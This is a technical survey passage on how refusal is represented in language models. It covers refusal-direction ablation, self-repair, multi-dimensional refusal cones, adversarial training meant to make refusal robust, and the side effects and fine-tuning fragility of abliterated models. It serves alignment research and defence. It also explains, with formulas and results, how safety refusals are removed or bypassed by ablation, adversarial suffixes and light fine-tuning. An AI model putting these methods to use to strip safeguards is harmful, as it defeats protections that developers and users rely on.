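The evidence fits a model whose recognition of harm may be deep, but whose link from recognition to refusal, learned in safety training, is shallow. The effect of deleting a few formatting tokens from the template is also consistent with this, because Llama-3 then refused far fewer harmful requests even though the requests themselves were unchanged.

To separate a model's recognition of harm from the link between recognition and refusal, an experiment needs a measure of recognition other than refusal. The "Certainly" or "No" task provides one, as do the moral judgement tests that Reblitz-Richardson ran after ablating the refusal direction. By the latter measure, the ablation seems to have cut little more than the link in OLMo-3, but in Llama-3.1 it also damaged something that moral judgement depends on.

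A sharper test would combine the two designs. The experimenter would ablate the refusal direction and ask the model whether each request was harmful, with the possible answers labelled A and B in random order so that neither sounded like a refusal. If accuracy stayed high, the model could still judge harm after it stopped refusing. If accuracy fell much further than after ablating random directions, that judgement would depend partly on the refusal direction. In the reverse experiment, the experimenter would ablate the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and check whether the refusal signal still formed at the template token. This would show how much refusal depends on that representation of harm.

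Even a clean separation would not prove that recognition is deep. In the fine-tuning test by Zhao and colleagues, training rewarded compliance and did not penalise recognising harm, so it is not surprising that recognition survived. A fair test of its depth would be to try to remove recognition itself, then measure what else the model lost and how easily recognition came back.

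## Redundancy and self-repair

A model could have more than one link between recognising harm and refusing, so that it would still refuse after losing any one of them. This redundancy would count against calling refusal shallow, even if each link were a single direction.

### Routes and dimensions

Suppose a hypothetical model refuses when a + b ≥ 1, where a and b are an activation's projections onto two orthogonal directions, and that a and b are both zero on harmless requests. Refusal in this model could be redundant in several ways.

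Many components may write to the same direction. If three attention heads each add 0.5 to a and nothing adds to b, disabling one head leaves a total of 1.0 and the model still refuses. Ablating the direction removes all three contributions, so the spare head does not protect against this.

Several directions may each be enough to produce the behaviour. If a harmful request gives a = 1.2 and b = 1.2 along two such directions, the model still refuses after losing either one.

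A backup may also stay silent until the main route fails. Suppose that a = 1.2 on harmful requests and that a later layer computes

b = max(0, h − a)

where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Normally b is 0, so every measurement on the intact model finds refusal along one direction. Ablating that direction sets a to 0, b rises to 1, and the model still refuses. The number of dimensions that refusal occupies in ordinary use therefore puts no limit on the number of routes to it.

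This backup needs to receive h by a path that bypasses a. If it computed b = max(0, 1 − a) for every request, b would also be 1 on harmless requests, where a is already 0, and the model would refuse everything.

Two directions can also be less robust than one. If a and b are both 0.6, the model refuses only because their combined effect is large enough, so removing either one stops the refusal.

| Arrangement | (a, b) on a harmful request | After ablating a | After ablating the difference-in-means direction |
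|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, one direction | (1.5, 0) | Stops refusing | Stops refusing |
| Two directions, both needed | (0.6, 0.6) | Stops refusing | Stops refusing |
| Two directions, either enough | (1.2, 1.2) | Still refuses | Stops refusing |
| One direction and a silent backup | (1.2, 0) | Still refuses | Still refuses |

The third row shows that a successful ablation doesn't prove there was only one route. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages is (1.2, 1.2), which scales to the unit vector (0.71, 0.71). Ablating that one direction takes the activation to (0, 0) and cuts both routes.

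### How networks compensate for missing parts

Real networks often compensate for an ablated part in the same run, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then tracked the model's preferred next token by its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

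In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to add much more to the answer's logit than usual. The later MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers lowering the logit less.

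A loss of suppression can look like repair even when no other component has taken over the missing one's work. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. An experimenter would record this as 70% repair, even though neither component now contributes to the logit.

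Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of a set of facts. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

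Some of this repair is a by-product of normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final activation by a number proportional to the activation's size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the activation, so the model divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. If the head contributes 0.5 to a correct-token logit of 12, and ablating it scales up the rest by 2%, the remaining 11.5 becomes 11.73. The logit therefore falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

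Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation contributes roughly 30%, though they describe this figure as a share of the repair in one place and as a share of the head's direct effect in another. They also traced much of the repair to small sets of neurons that stop suppressing an answer. These neurons differed between prompts. After one head was ablated, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

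Replacing a component's output with a meaningless vector of the same size helps separate these effects. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used such controls in an image model and found that the compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

### Do backups switch on?

The best-known candidates for real backups are attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name into the next position. When experimenters ablate the main name-copying heads, certain later heads copy the name instead. Rushing and Nanda report that these later heads also copy names when given the activation that the main heads normally receive. They suggest that many heads can do the same task, and that the earliest one to do it also signals that it is done.

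Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on. They asked four chat models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, they set it to a series of strengths λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 carries no information about the answer and −1 is its value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted the line

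E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the main signal is neutral, and γ measures how that contribution changes with the main signal. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of them, so they contributed more to the correct verdict as the main signal weakened. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B changed from −2.1 (against the correct verdict) to +3.9 (in favour of it) as the experimenters pushed the main signal away from its normal value.

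Ahmad and colleagues reason that a backup should stay inactive until the main signal falls below some level, whereas these contributions changed along a nearly straight line. But the invented backup above would also produce a nearly straight line in this test, because b rises steadily once a drops below 1. A stronger argument is that neurons like the one in Gemma were already active in the intact model, opposing the correct verdict, whereas the invented backup does nothing until the main route weakens.

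The same test could be applied to ten of the name-copying circuit's heads in GPT-2 Small. Seven followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's finding that some of them can do the main heads' job. Ahmad and colleagues tested the four larger models on only one task, using directions chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions they found may not hold elsewhere.

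Layers can counteract each other even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When a layer's output was cancelled, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%.

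Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, which does not have this pattern, so more than one mechanism must be involved. A network can learn to compensate before it has any safety training, so some compensation after an edit to refusal is expected and isn't evidence that safety training built a backup.

### What self-repair means for the refusal direction

Later layers can compensate for a change made at one layer, which is one reason to ablate a direction at every layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to a model's activations at one layer and found that its effect faded over the following layers, as the activations moved back towards their usual values. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated a direction at all 80 layers of a model for this reason. Most instances of the behaviour disappeared, but nine survived in one half of the experiment and five in the other.

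Ablating a direction at every layer blocks any repair along that direction, but the model could still repair the behaviour along others. If refusal had a strong backup that was normally inactive, refusal should have survived Arditi and colleagues' edit, but in Llama-3 8B it almost vanished. This is good evidence that the model had no backup capable of taking over on those prompts, and it counts in favour of calling refusal shallow.

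However, an ablation test can only reveal the routes that its prompts activate. For example, the edited Llama-2 models avoided most harmful answers only with their default system prompt.

The 70% figure from the Chinchilla model describes how much of a logit came back after one layer was removed. Directional ablation acts on every layer, so the figure does not directly apply to refusal. A model can also recover 70% of a logit and still change its answer if the remaining loss puts another token ahead.

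### Removing each layer's own direction

A 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems at first to show that refusal is redundant across layers. Its author computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the model's 32 layers. Ablating these directions one layer at a time had the strongest effect at layer 12. The author then compared three edits on 100 harmful requests.

| Edit | Counted as compliant | Refusal score after the edit |
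|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, removed at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, removed at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but with layer 12 left alone | 98% | −0.96 |

The refusal score comes from the model's logits, and a lower score means the model is less likely to refuse. Leaving out layer 12 made almost no difference by either measure. The author concludes that no single layer is necessary and that the model implements refusal redundantly.

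The gap between 97% and 98% is one request and may not be real. The author counted refusals by searching for keywords, and attributes the remaining 3% under the first two edits to false matches, such as a compliant answer that contained the phrase "cannot be overstated". All three edits may have removed refusal completely, in which case any difference between them would not appear in the compliance rates.

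Skipping one layer should matter so little because of the residual stream. If the edit does not remove the refusal signal at layer 12, the signal passes to layer 13, where the edit subtracts that layer's own direction. The directions at the two layers are probably similar, because the stream at layer 13 is the stream at layer 12 plus one layer's output. Most of the later layers then never receive the signal.

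The experiment shows that the signal is present at many layers, and that removing it at 31 of them makes it unnecessary to remove it at the 32nd. If the model had an independent backup, it would have kept refusing. It stopped refusing under all three edits, so the edit at layer 12 was redundant.

To look for a backup, an experimenter could remove the refusal direction at every layer up to the 12th and leave the later layers unchanged. If the refusal signal reappeared at layer 20, later layers must have rebuilt it from other information about the request. If it stayed absent and the model complied, the later layers either lacked such information or did not use it.

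### How many refusal directions are there?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for additional refusal directions at a single layer in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. They started from a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it to meet three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

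They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The aim was for every direction in the cone to control refusal. To check this, the researchers drew 256 directions at random from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked badly, though this happened more slowly in larger models.

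These cones are good evidence that refusal has more than one controlling direction, but not that refusal is hard to remove. Wollschläger and colleagues selected the directions so that ablating any one of them would stop refusal. If five directions were independent routes, each enough to produce refusal, the model would keep refusing after losing one. A five-dimensional cone is closer to the invented case in which a and b are both 0.6, since it gives an attacker more choices of which direction to ablate.

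Directions at right angles can also depend on each other. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the projection on r unchanged at that point in the network:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

Later layers process the edited activation nonlinearly. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the usual difference-in-means direction, a second refusal direction orthogonal to it also became weaker in later layers, and ablating the second direction weakened the first. Some of the directions in a cone may therefore be different ways of disturbing the same mechanism.

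"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" proposes a stricter test than orthogonality, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. The paper reports several directions that nearly pass, both with one another and with the difference-in-means direction. Ablating each of them still caused more compliance than ablating a random direction, though each new direction was less effective than the last.

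In Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose with each of these independent directions added to the ablation, and ablating four together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. But ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one, as we would expect if they all capture the same signal.

The invented threshold can reproduce this pattern. If the difference-in-means direction contributes 0.6 to a harmful request's total and four independent directions contribute 0.15 each, the total is 1.2 and the model refuses. Losing one small contribution leaves 1.05, and the model still refuses. Losing two leaves 0.9, and losing only the large one leaves 0.6, so the model complies in both cases. Such a model has some redundancy, because it can lose one small contribution and still refuse, but no direction or small group could produce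 refusal by itself. Totals would vary across real requests, so compliance would rise gradually with each ablation.

On this account, the other directions don't protect the model against ablation of the difference-in-means direction. They are representationally independent of that direction, so they should keep their strength when an experimenter ablates it. If they could sustain refusal without it, the ablation would not work as well as it does.

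The number of distinct mechanisms is also uncertain. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same example answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. To check that text in the prompt can influence one of the independent directions, they trained adversarial suffixes to suppress it. The suffixes bypassed refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. They also cite concurrent work by Pan and others, who found several independent refusal directions while studying how safety fine-tuning changes a model's activations.

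Joad and colleagues distinguish eleven kinds of refusal, but having many kinds of refusal is different from having a backup for one kind. Many refusals of the other kinds survived the ablation of the safety direction, which does not mean that safety refusals had a backup. A direction that makes a model decline an incomplete request protects against a complete request for a bomb tutorial only if it can also take over when the safety direction is missing.

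Representing a behaviour along more directions makes it more robust only if the remaining directions can still produce it when one is removed. Testing this requires removing a direction and checking whether the behaviour persists on the same requests, because counting the directions or measuring the angles between them cannot establish it.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Developers can also train a model to refuse when its refusal direction is missing. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first examined four kinds of jailbreak, including adversarial suffixes, automated rewording and templates written by people. In three models, all four shifted the activations of harmful requests roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the activations' projection onto that direction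 to its average for undisguised harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

This test shows that the jailbreaks succeed only when the refusal signal is weak, but not how they weaken it. An attack could interfere with the direction itself or make the request seem harmless at an earlier stage, and restoring the signal would bring back refusal in either case.

Yu and colleagues turned this finding into a form of adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well under the worst disturbance an attacker could cause:

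maximise over θ: the average over requests of min_δ S(x + δ)

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is a change of limited size to the activation x, and S is higher the more the model prefers refusing to complying. Finding the worst δ normally requires a search that takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues found that removing the refusal signal approximates the worst δ, so they did that instead, setting the activation's projection onto the refusal direction to its average for harmless requests. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests with the signal removed, and recomputed the direction for each batch of training examples. Across three models, this made a wide range of attacks less successful while preserving general abilities such as question answering.

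*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a similar method, which ablates the refusal direction at random during fine-tuning. It computes the direction once, before training. Its developers also tried updating the direction during training, but the updated versions were unstable and often failed to both cause refusal when added and stop it when ablated. They report that the fixed direction was enough to improve the model's safety.

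Training against a fixed direction could improve robustness in more than one way. Training the invented model with a = 1.2 and b = 0 to refuse while a is missing might raise b to 1.2 and preserve a, which would give refusal a second route. Alternatively, a might fade as b rises, which would move refusal to a new direction and still leave it with only one route. In either case, ablating the original direction would fail to stop refusal.

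A fair test therefore has to recompute the direction from the trained model. In both of these outcomes, ablating the new difference-in-means direction would stop refusal, because a single subtraction can disable two routes that are always active together. Recomputing the direction for each batch, as Yu and colleagues do, puts more pressure on the model, because moving refusal to a new direction protects it only briefly.

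*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly aims to build redundancy. Each round of training identifies the model's current refusal direction, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests while that direction and all the earlier ones are ablated. Separately, the model is trained on harmless requests, with nothing ablated, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. This procedure comes closest to building the kind of redundancy that would count against shallowness, because each new mechanism has to work without the earlier ones.

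The same idea could be used to measure redundancy in a model that has had no such training. An experimenter would ablate the refusal direction, find a new one in the edited model, ablate that too, and count the rounds until the model stopped refusing. The invented model with a silent backup would take two rounds, although it looks one-dimensional when intact. Each round would need a control that ablates the same number of random directions, and a check on other abilities, since the experiments on BERT showed that repeated removal can do a lot of damage. The count would still miss redundancy among routes that are always active together, because a single ablation can remove them all.

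Robustness can also increase without any new dimension. If training raised a from 1.2 to 3, a jailbreak that lowers a by 1 would no longer prevent refusal, but ablating the direction would remove refusal as completely as before. Latent adversarial training exposes a model to harmful changes in its activations without restricting them to the refusal direction. The model could learn to withstand these changes by adding routes to refusal or by strengthening the one it has. To show that redundancy made the model more robust, an experiment would have to measure both the number of routes and the model's robustness before and after training.

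Extra routes from recognition to refusal also leave the model dependent on recognising harm. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording can prevent this recognition. In the invented model, such a rewording sets h to 0, so neither the main route nor the backup activates.

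## The cost of removal

A behaviour that depends on a single route can still be hard to remove. The difficulty depends on how much effort it takes to find an intervention, how large the intervention is, and how much other damage it does. People who call refusal easy to remove may mean any of these, and a behaviour that is easy to remove in one respect can be hard to remove in another.

### Effort, size and damage

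Effort includes data, computing and access. The edit by Arditi and colleagues needed few prompts and little computing, but it required the model's weights, so someone who can only send prompts to a model can't make it. Effort also depends on what researchers know. Removing refusal this way took a research project in 2024. Researchers can now follow a published method, although the models themselves haven't changed.

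There are several ways to measure the size of an edit. Rank counts the independent directions it changes, norm measures how far it moves the weights or activations, and divergence measures how much it changes the model's predictions. An edit can be large by one measure and small by another. Fine-tuning can change every weight very slightly, which gives a high rank and a small norm, while a rank-one edit can move the activations arbitrarily far.

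Directional ablation subtracts r(r·x) from the activation x, so its size relative to the activation is

‖r(r·x)‖ / ‖x‖ = |r·x| / ‖x‖ = |cos(r, x)|

The same edit therefore changes the activations more on some prompts than on others. The cosine similarities that Epifantsev and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B imply that ablation at one layer would change the activations by about 12% of their length on hazardous questions that the model mostly refuses, but by only 3% on benign ones. Most benchmark questions are benign, so benchmark scores may hardly change partly because the edit removes little from the activations.

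A smaller edit doesn't always do less damage. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studies features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many narrower components. Isolated features need a large push to change the model's behaviour. Features with many close neighbours can respond to a small push, but the push may activate the neighbours too.

### Measuring damage against the share removed

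An edit that removes nothing can leave every benchmark score unchanged, so a damage figure means little without the share of the behaviour that the edit removed. An experimenter can vary that share by ablating only part of the direction:

x′ = x − λr(r·x), with λ between 0 and 1

Suppose removing 40% of a model's refusals lowers its score on a benchmark by 0.2 points, and removing 98% lowers it by 1 point. For some other disposition, removing 40% also lowers the score by 0.2 points, but removing 98% lowers it by 15. A test at 40% would not distinguish the two, but a plot of the drop in score against the share removed would.

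The share also depends on how the behaviour is defined. When Joad and colleagues built a direction from examples of all eleven kinds of refusal, not just safety refusals, ablating it suppressed refusal broadly. Someone who wants to remove every kind of refusal should measure the damage from ablating this broader direction, even if ablating the safety direction does less damage.

The damage also needs a comparison with random edits, because any disturbance can change a model's behaviour. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered models along a direction for pain, offered them a button, and compared how often they pressed it again after a sham press and after a real one. The difference was 58 percentage points with the pain direction and 52 with a random direction, so nearly all of the apparent relief-seeking came from the steering itself rather than from the pain direction.

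*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) divides each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of eight random vectors of the same length. If that standard deviation is 3 points, a 12-point effect counts as 4. With only eight vectors, the standard deviation is uncertain by roughly a quarter, so small differences on this scale mean little.

Random edits should match the real edit in size as well as rank. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between an activation and a random direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Ablating a random direction therefore changes the activation by about 1.6% of its length, compared with 12% for ablating the refusal direction on hazardous questions, even though both edits have rank one.

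Matching the length may not be enough either, since later layers respond more to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead matches edits by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Using 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B, it also found opposite weaknesses in two common controls. Nearly all the random vectors were at right angles to the target direction, so they are easy to beat. Vectors built from the same examples with randomly flipped labels often pointed partly along the target, so they can contain some of the effect they are supposed to rule out.

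A random edit shows whether the damage is specific to the concept, but we also need to know how much damage removing other concepts does. In BERT, removing part-of-speech information damaged word prediction much more than removing phrase boundaries did. Removing a similar range of concepts from a chat model, using the same method and benchmarks for each, would show whether removing refusal does unusually little damage.

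### Seven behaviours under a limit on damage

The closest published model for such a comparison comes from Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*. He asked how strongly an experimenter can steer a behaviour before the model loses more than a set amount of ability. He used four chat models of seven to eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's opinion
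- refusal
- hallucination
- corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown
- survival instinct
- preferring immediate rewards to later ones
- coordinating with other AI systems

For each behaviour, Raj took the difference-in-means direction between answers that show it and answers that don't. He then steered along this direction at one layer, with a positive α to strengthen the behaviour or a negative α to weaken it. Each test question had two possible answers, and he measured the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

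He chose the α that changed the behaviour most in the intended direction, subject to

min over k of L_k(α) ≥ −ε

Here k runs over three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. L_k is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k, and ε is the permitted loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Taking the minimum prevents a gain on one benchmark from offsetting a loss on another.

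This rule is strict enough to fail an edit that leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose an edit corrects 45 of 1,500 answers and makes 45 others wrong. The lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy is about 1.2 points below zero, which is past the 1-point limit.

Raj then fixed each setting and tested it on new questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two signs of α give 56 combinations. In some combinations, every non-zero α he tried either broke the limit or failed to move the behaviour in the intended direction, so he left the model unchanged.

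| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable setting | Still passed on new questions | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

To pass, a setting had to change the behaviour on new questions and stay within the limit on all three benchmarks. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings changed the behaviour, but only nine stayed within the limit. All 24 had met the limit on the questions used to choose them, so an edit chosen because it looks harmless on some questions can do more damage than it appears to. Raj adds that some failures at 1 point may be due to wide confidence intervals rather than a real loss of ability.

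Across the settings, the learned directions changed the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Random directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount changed it by no more than 1.4 points on average in any of the four models. The learned directions did better than nearly all the random directions of equal length in 105 of 109 settings, but better than nearly all the directions with shuffled labels in only 79. The lower count is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that shuffled directions can keep part of the target.

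The 3-point limit did not cover GSM8K or perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. With settings chosen to meet the limit, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Even so, a model can stay within 3 points on three benchmarks and lose noticeably more on a fourth.

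When the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing between two, steering against refusal lowered their average refusal score only from 2.62 to 2.25 on a 0-to-4 scale. In Llama 3.1, 7 of the 24 answers with weakened refusal did not finish within the 4,096-token limit. Raj excluded these cases before scoring, so the refusal scores don't reflect this damage.

Refusal barely changed in Raj's experiment, although Arditi and colleagues removed nearly all refusals with small losses on most benchmarks. One likely reason is that Raj added the same vector to every activation from the start of the answer, whatever the prompt, whereas ablation, the method Arditi and colleagues used, does little where the refusal direction is nearly absent. How much damage changing a behaviour does therefore depends partly on the method. Raj's experiment steers behaviours up or down within a limit, so it doesn't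 measure how much damage removing any of them completely would do.

Raj also tested whether the angle between two behaviours' directions predicts side effects. For every pair of behaviours, he compared the cosine similarity of their directions with the effect of steering one on the other. The rank correlation was 0.29 when he kept the signs and 0.04 when he compared only the sizes. The angle therefore weakly predicted whether the second behaviour would increase or decrease, and barely predicted by how much.

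### Low damage and modularity

A behaviour is modular if little else in the model depends on it. Removing a modular behaviour does little damage to the rest of the model, however complex the behaviour is. For example, deleting a model's knowledge of Welsh would probably not change its scores on English benchmarks, but this would not show that Welsh is simple or that the model had learned it from a few examples.

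A behaviour is shallow only if removing it does little damage, takes only a small change, and lasts. If deleting Welsh took a large edit, or if the model quickly recovered it from what was left, Welsh would be modular without being shallow. Likewise, if removing refusal leaves the MMLU score unchanged, this shows only that refusal is fairly separate from the knowledge MMLU tests.

High damage is ambiguous too, because it may come from the edit rather than the behaviour. For example, steering a model towards an unrelated behaviour can weaken its refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) attributes this to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction, although removing the overlap only partly restored safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) trained a direction to capture the harmful part of a steering vector. Subtracting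 that direction from the vector preserved both the model's safety and the intended effect. An experimenter who had tested only the original vector might have concluded that the behaviour could not be separated from safety.

Strengthening a behaviour can also affect general performance differently from removing it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified features linked to refusal in Phi and Llama models, which made the models harder to jailbreak but lowered their general performance. The paper suggests that the features lack modularity. Ablating the refusal direction had done little measured damage in other models, which is evidence for modularity. Both results could occur in the same model, since amplifying a feature can interfere with processing that does not depend on it at its normal strength.

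### What standard benchmarks can miss

Most standard benchmarks test knowledge and skill, and many are multiple-choice, which is a poor format for finding out what refusal was doing. When Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability it gave to the correct letter on their hazardous multiple-choice questions hardly changed. But the model refused fewer of the open-ended versions, most of which it had refused before the removal.

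Factual benchmarks can also miss large changes in a model's choices. *The Pain Axis* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model answered 138 of 200 questions correctly with the pain vector and 137 without it. The vector nevertheless made the model choose harmful options over harmless ones.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes of this kind after the removal of refusal. He tested two recent chat models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, along with versions of each whose refusal direction someone else had removed. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It was given a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate, then predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the following week. With 60 shares, 18 weeks and five attempts at each prediction, each model made 5,400 decisions.

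The original models never refused this task, so there were no refusals to remove. But the edited models predicted a market rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered this comparison in advance. The shift appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, and it did not improve the predictions.

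Other differences came from exploratory analyses. When required to write a sentence admitting a weakness in their own decision, the edited models used fewer words of doubt and risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. The edited models still followed the required output format, and Qwen scored the same before and after the edit on the other instruction-following checks, so testing only whether the models could do the task would have revealed few problems.

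These results suggest that removing refusal also changes how a model weighs uncertain evidence. They fit the lower TruthfulQA scores that Arditi and colleagues found. But Fafuła did not test random edits of the same size, so the optimism might come from disturbing the weights at all rather than from removing refusal. The study also covers only one task in one language, and its edited models all come from a single supplier whose exact procedure isn't public.

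A random edit would help distinguish between these explanations. If it made the models equally optimistic, we would learn little about refusal from the shift. If only the refusal edit had this effect, the direction would control more than refusals, and removing it would have more side effects than the MMLU and GSM8K scores suggest.

### Cheap to edit or cheap to train away

How hard a behaviour is to remove, like how fragile it is, depends on the kind of change. For example, in the invented model whose refusal signal rose from 1.2 to 3, refusal is easy to edit out but stable under jailbreak prompts. It could also be stable under further training on ordinary data, if changing the refusal signal would not reduce the training loss.

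Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, tried to predict from a model's activations how well refusal would survive further training. They start with contrastive principal component analysis, which looks for directions along which the aligned model's activations vary a lot and the base model's vary little. At layer ℓ it gives the direction v_ℓ. Their Geometric Fragility Score is then

GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) · |d_ℓ| · (1 − |cos(v_ℓ, r_ℓ)|)

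where the sum runs over all L layers and r_ℓ is the difference-in-means refusal direction. The term d_ℓ measures how well v_ℓ separates harmful from harmless prompts. It is the difference between their average projections, divided by the standard deviation within the two groups. A higher score is supposed to mean that refusal is more fragile.

If d is 3 and the cosine is 0.2 at a layer halfway through the model, the layer contributes 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2. With a cosine of 0.6, it would contribute 0.5 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.6. Greater overlap with the refusal direction therefore lowers the predicted fragility. The popular argument, that safety is fragile because it depends on the refusal direction, would imply the opposite.

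To test the score, they fine-tuned seven models on small sets of harmless instructions, using low-rank updates. They then measured how often the models complied with 50 harmful requests. The table gives the results for the four core models and the layer-averaged cosine between v_ℓ and the refusal direction.

| Model | Score | Overlap with refusal direction | Compliance before training | Compliance after 200 harmless examples |
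|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.469 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.597 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Gemma had the lowest score and the greatest overlap, and it was the only model that still refused some harmful requests. Its 0.68 is the average of three runs, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.80. The three additional models all had higher scores than Gemma and also reached 1.00.

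This is weak support for the score. Mistral complied with most harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and Llama with nearly a third, so neither is a good test of whether safety survives. Five of the seven models started out safe, and only Gemma stayed below full compliance. A score unrelated to fragility would still have ranked Gemma lowest among those five one time in five. The fine-tuning test left out two models with even lower scores, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, which would have made it more informative.

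Gemma complied with every harmful request after training on 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150 harmless examples, and refused some only after training on 200. The smaller sets have one run each, so part of this pattern may be chance. But after 10 examples, Gemma's refusals looked no harder to remove than the other models'.

Lee, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one kind of fine-tuning on a small, varied group of models. They describe their result as an association rather than a calibrated forecast, and they have not shown that overlap with the refusal direction protects a model. Computing the score also requires a matching base model, and their prompts were all in English.

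They also tried removing refusal by ablating single directions. In Gemma, the most effective edit lowered refusals from 96 to 92 out of 100 harmful requests, a difference that could be chance. In Qwen, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered them from 86 to 68. These edits acted at only one layer, which made them much weaker than ablation at every layer, and a stronger edit might well have worked on Gemma. Still, Gemma kept nearly all its refusals under one small edit and lost them all after training on 10 harmless examples, a difference that a single measure of how easily a model loses its refusals would hide.

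### Does the training recipe change the cost?

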